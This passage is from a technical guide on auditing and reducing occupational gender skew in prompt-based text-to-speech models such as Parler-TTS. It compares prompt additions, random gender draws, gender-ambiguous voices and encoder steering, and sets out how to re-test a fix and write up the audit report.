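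Ross and colleagues also predict that people will hear a narrower range of voices as these systems spread through education and entertainment. This is conjecture. Whether it happens depends on how many products use voices designed from prompts, how often users specify an accent or gender, and whether future models have the same defaults.

If exposure does change beliefs, some of these skews could be beneficial. Parler-TTS Large v1 gives nearly all its CEOs and sheriffs women's voices, which should then weaken the stereotype that these are men's jobs. Van der Linden and colleagues make a similar point about personas, where overrepresenting women in high-status jobs could count as aspirational. An auditor who treats every difference from workforce demographics as harmful would miss this possibility.

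A randomised experiment could test the third step. One group would hear stories in which every nurse is a woman and every electrician a man, and another would hear the same stories with an even mix of women and men in each job. The speakers would mention their jobs so that listeners could connect the voice with the work. A week later, both groups would estimate the percentage of women in each job and rate how well each job would suit them personally. A difference between the groups would be direct evidence that the mix of voices matters, and its size would help developers decide how much recognition to give up for a more balanced mix.

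## Reducing the shift and checking the result

The easiest remedy for a skewed prompt is to add a few words to it. Kuan and Lee tried three additions on 27 jobs and all four Parler-TTS models:

- "paying attention to diversity";
- "recognizing that this occupation can be male or female";
- "if all individuals can be … irrespective of their gender", with the job in the gap, which they adapted from a study of image generators.

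### What the added phrases did

"Chef" and "CEO" weren't among the 27 jobs. The table gives the female-voice share in percent for three that were.

| Model | Prompt | Job alone | "Diversity" | "Male or female" | "Irrespective" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large v1 | Fisherman | 10.4 | 45.8 | 62.0 | 66.8 |
| Large v1 | Electrician | 62.8 | 76.4 | 89.8 | 99.6 |
| Large v1 | Nurse | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
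| Mini v0.1 | Fisherman | 15.4 | 15.2 | 94.6 | 24.2 |
| Mini v0.1 | Electrician | 10.4 | 11.6 | 97.6 | 46.9 |
| Mini v0.1 | Nurse | 76.2 | 61.6 | 95.0 | 65.4 |

The diversity phrase worked best. On Large v1, where the person prompts average 81.1%, it moved "fisherman" about halfway to that average and "electrician" about three quarters of the way. On Mini v0.1, where the person prompts average 10.1%, it lowered "nurse" by 15 points but left it far above the average. It had no effect on "nurse" on Large v1 or "fisherman" on Mini v0.1.

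The phrase's success on Large v1 may have little to do with stereotypes. All ten male-leaning jobs gained women's voices, while none of the 17 female-leaning jobs lost more than 0.2 points. A phrase that simply favoured women's voices would have the same effect.

On Mini v0.1, the "male or female" phrase overcorrected, making 92% to 99% of the voices female for each of the 27 jobs, with "midwife" the lowest. An auditor who only compared jobs with each other would mistake this for success, because the gap between "fisherman" and "nurse" shrank from 61 points to less than 1. The "irrespective" phrase also reversed the skew of "electrician" on Large v1. The share of female voices had been below the default, but with the phrase nearly all the voices were female.

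Either gender word in "can be male or female" may push Parler-TTS toward that gender, even though a human reader would understand that the choice is open. The model learned from captions in which "male" or "female" normally states the speaker's gender. The order may also matter, since "female" comes last, but nobody has published a test with the order reversed. The two words can't be the whole explanation, because the "irrespective" phrase contains neither. A useful check would add each phrase to the control too, for example "act like a person, recognizing that this person can be male or female". If that also produced 95% female voices on Mini v0.1, the phrase would be setting the gender regardless of the job. Kuan and Lee published no such control.

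These shares are a more reliable guide than the paper's summary tables of residuals. According to the paper's text, a positive residual means that bias fell. But for "nurse" on Mini v0.1, the tables give −4.62 for the diversity phrase, which brought the share closer to the no-prompt control, and +5.38 for the "male or female" phrase, which moved it further away. For female-leaning jobs, the sign mostly shows whether the voices became more female.

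In *The Binding Effect*, Chen and colleagues call generic diversity prompts insufficient and adding contextual attributes more feasible, but report no figures for either. Their other results suggest caution, since an added attribute such as high status can itself change the speaker's gender.

### Specifying the voice instead

Users can state the speaker's attributes, as in "a woman in her forties with a low, unhurried voice", instead of leaving the model to infer them. They have to decide on every trait they care about, because the model still fills in the rest, and the voice may not match the description. Lyth and King's system, for example, followed requests for an accent much less reliably than requests for a gender.

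Fixing the speaker and letting the role change only the delivery reduces gender shifts more reliably, but it limits users to the available voices. A stereotype can still affect the delivery or the choice of preset voice.

If the product has a prompt rewriter, the developer can instruct it not to add a gender that the user didn't mention. On its own, this rule leaves the choice to the speech model, and Mini v0.1 would produce mostly men's voices. The rewriter could instead describe the delivery without being given the speaker's gender, and the software could add the gender afterwards. That would prevent the rewriter from giving women warm tones and men analytical ones. The developer would have to maintain this extra step and test it again whenever the language model changes.

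### Drawing the speaker's gender at random

The software can draw "woman" or "man" at random and add the word to any prompt that leaves gender open. Suppose the target for "CEO" is an even split. Without the draw, 500 "CEO" clips included 467 women's voices on Large v1 and 88 on Mini v0.1. With the draw, both models would receive about 250 requests for a woman. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 11.2, so the number of requests would fall between 228 and 272 in about 95% of batches. If the developer knows the batch size in advance, shuffling a list of 250 "woman" and 250 "man" labels removes this variation.

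The model won't always obey. If it produces the wrong gender 6% of the time in both directions, the errors cancel at an even split:

250 × 0.94 + 250 × 0.06 = 250 women's voices.

They don't cancel at other targets. For a target of 30%, or 150 women's voices, requesting 150 women would produce

150 × 0.94 + 350 × 0.06 = 162.

Requesting 136 women would bring the expected number back to about 150. Errors can also be more common for one gender than the other. If the model followed 99% of requests for a woman but only 89% of requests for a man, an even draw would produce 275 women's voices. The developer should measure these rates separately for each job, because a word such as "fisherman" may make the model less likely to follow a request for a woman.

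This method has the clearest effect on the mix of voices, but it has drawbacks. Some users will get a voice they didn't expect, and the developer has to choose and defend a target. For a recurring character, the developer has to draw once and save the voice, or the speaker could change between lines. The draw also leaves age, accent and every other trait to the model.

### Gender-ambiguous voices

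Designers can avoid choosing between a male and a female voice by using one that listeners can't easily classify. Székely, Gustafson and Torre (2023), in *Prosody-controllable gender-ambiguous speech synthesis*, trained a model on 9.8 hours of speech from one woman and the same amount from one man, then blended the numbers that represent the two speakers. They used a gender classifier to find promising blends and tested three on 33 listeners. On a scale from 1 (female) to 5 (male), with 3 for ambiguous, all three blends averaged 2.7, compared with 1.2 and 4.8 for the unblended voices.

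Shifting the blended voice's pitch setting by up to 10% in either direction left it ambiguous. The average pitch of its sentences then covered about 35 Hz, compared with about 50 Hz for each original speaker, so an ambiguous voice may have less room for expression. *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices* (2024) instead gave male voices a feminine speaking style.

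Experiments with robots suggest that gender-ambiguous voices can weaken stereotypes. In a video study with 111 participants, Torre, Lagerstedt and colleagues (2023) found that an ambiguous voice could make people less likely to assign a gender to a robot with a stereotyped body or job (*Can a gender-ambiguous voice reduce gender stereotypes in human-robot interactions?*). De Cet, Sturdee and colleagues (2025) asked people to draw a robot after hearing it speak, and those who heard an ambiguous voice were less likely to give it a gender (*Sketching Robots*). But in *From Voice to Form* (2026), 45 people built robots after hearing different voices, and their explicit ratings of the robots didn't differ between ambiguous, feminine and masculine voices.

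In *Hearing Ambiguity*, De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues (2025) played six gender-ambiguous voices to 74 men, 74 women and 74 non-binary people in the UK. Non-binary listeners trusted the voices less than the other two groups did. Trust varied even more by voice than by listener gender, with averages from 3.7 to 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 6. The most trusted voice was also the only one with a British accent, which may explain part of its lead. The study included no ordinary male or female voices, so it can't show whether ambiguity itself reduces trust.

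For a product with many characters, the bigger drawback is the loss of variety. Using one ambiguous voice for every nurse and every CEO would remove the difference between the jobs, but users would never hear a recognisably male nurse or female CEO.

### Steering the model

Developers with access to a model's internals can change the numbers that the text encoder passes to the speech generator. In their steering paper, Chen and colleagues first collected 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in gender, such as "a woman speaking with a warm tone" and "a man speaking with a warm tone". They averaged the difference between the encoder's numbers for the two prompts in each pair. This average, *d*, is the direction from female to male. They then added a multiple of it to the numbers for every prompt without a gender word:

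new numbers = old numbers + α × *d*.

The researchers chose the strength, α, using 500 prompts and tested it on 12,800 others. For comparison, they tested their added sentence telling the model not to infer gender. The table gives the female-voice share in percent.

| Model | Before | With the sentence | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler-TTS Mini | 78.1 | 86.1 | 52.4 |
| Parler-TTS Large | 74.8 | 79.5 | 51.3 |
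| PromptTTS++ | 27.3 | 38.9 | 50.8 |
| VoxInstruct | 61.5 | 56.8 | 55.9 |

The sentence made both Parler models more skewed. On PromptTTS++, it improved the overall share but raised the share for prompts that named only a career from 53% to 78%.

Steering brought the overall split between female and male voices much closer to even, but results varied widely by type of prompt. On Parler-TTS Large, steered prompts with only a career still produced 72% female voices, while those with a career, a status and a personality word produced 34%. With steering, that model's transcription error rate rose from 25% to 28%. A program that predicts how natural a voice sounds also gave all four models slightly lower scores with steering. Chen and colleagues left listening tests for future work.

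The strength, α, also needs careful tuning. On PromptTTS++, the share of female voices in the tuning set was 100% at an α of −1, 49% at −0.25 and zero at +1.

Steering switches off only when the prompt contains "male", "female", "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl" as a separate word, so "waitress", "businessman" and "she" don't switch it off. On the Parler models, steering pushes towards men's voices, so it could produce a man's voice when a user asks for a waitress. A random draw that used the same word list would have this problem too.

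### Does a surface fix only hide the bias?

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) raised this objection to two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Both methods greatly reduced the bias by the usual definition, but Gonen and Goldberg could still recover it from the distances between supposedly neutral words.

Steering doesn't change the distances between prompts, because it adds the same amount to every prompt. The results on Parler-TTS fit this, as descriptors ranked by female-voice share kept almost the same order after steering. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.91 to 0.92, close to the maximum of about 0.93 to 0.95 that random variation would allow. The shares also spread further apart, with their standard deviation rising from 14 to 18 points on Mini and from 18 to 26 on Large.

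The differences probably grew because the original shares were crowded near 100%. Suppose two jobs have shares of 99% and 88%, and steering lowers the log-odds of both by 2. The new shares are 93% and 50%, so the gap grows from 11 points to 43. Balancing the average can therefore make a stereotype easier to hear. In PromptTTS++, however, steering did reduce the differences between descriptors. The standard deviation fell from 33 to 11 points, and the correlation was only 0.69.

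The association remains in the encoder, but if a random draw gives "nurse" and "electrician" the same mix of male and female voices, it no longer affects which gender users hear. This works only for gender, and only for requests that pass through the draw. The same association could still make nurses sound softer or CEOs slower. Removing it would mean retraining the model, which most product teams can't do, but they can test whether it still affects the traits their fix doesn't change.

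### The re-test

To check a fix, the auditor repeats the original comparison with new clips, using the same transcripts, templates and controls. The fix has to apply to the control prompts too, or a change that affects every prompt would look like a change specific to job prompts.

The auditor should also set the acceptable range in advance, for example 45% to 55% female voices. With 500 independent clips, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 4.4 points, so the whole confidence interval fits inside that range only if the measured share is between 49.4% and 50.6%. With 2,000 clips, the margin is about 2.2 points, and any share from 47.2% to 52.8% passes.

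The test should include some jobs that weren't used to tune the steering. Chen and colleagues tuned and tested steering on different prompts, but they built both sets from the same descriptors and templates, so the results don't show how well steering handles an unfamiliar job title. The new jobs should include some that lean male, some that lean female and some close to the default.

Next, the auditor compares pitch and speaking rate within each gender, for example women's "CEO" voices with women's "person" voices. Choosing each clip's gender at random makes this easier. Large v1 originally produced only 33 men's voices for "CEO" in 500 clips, which is too few for a precise comparison. An even draw would produce about 250.

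Listeners then rate the voices for status and solidarity without seeing the job. They may judge male and female voices differently even when there are equal numbers of each. In *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, listeners described male and female voices differently even when the words were the same. The auditor can check whether changing the prompt from "person" to "CEO" raises status ratings as much for women's voices as for men's. If ratings rise by 0.6 points for men and 0.1 for women, the role still gives men more authority, even though the fix has balanced the number of male and female voices.

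Finally, the auditor checks for damage. Prompts such as "a female CEO" and "waitress" should still produce women, and word errors shouldn't rise.

### What the audit report should state

Another team should be able to repeat the audit from the report alone. It should include:

- the product, model version, date and mode, and whether a prompt rewriter was active;
- every style prompt, control prompt and transcript, word for word;
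- the number of clips for each combination and the sampling settings (for Kuan and Lee, temperature 1.0, top-k 50 and top-p 0.9), with random seeds where the product allows them;
- the raw counts of women's and men's voices for every job, control and template, not only percentages or residuals;
- the version of each classifier, its error rate on clips made with job prompts, and the number of clips excluded and why (Chen and colleagues dropped seven that were shorter than 0.1 seconds);
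- the number of listeners, where they live, what they heard and the exact questions;
- the yardstick or target share, who chose it and why;
- the exact wording or strength of any fix, the words that switch it off, and the results before and after for every job, including those that got worse;
- the code and, where the licence allows, the audio. For a closed product, the recordings may be the only evidence left after the vendor updates the model.
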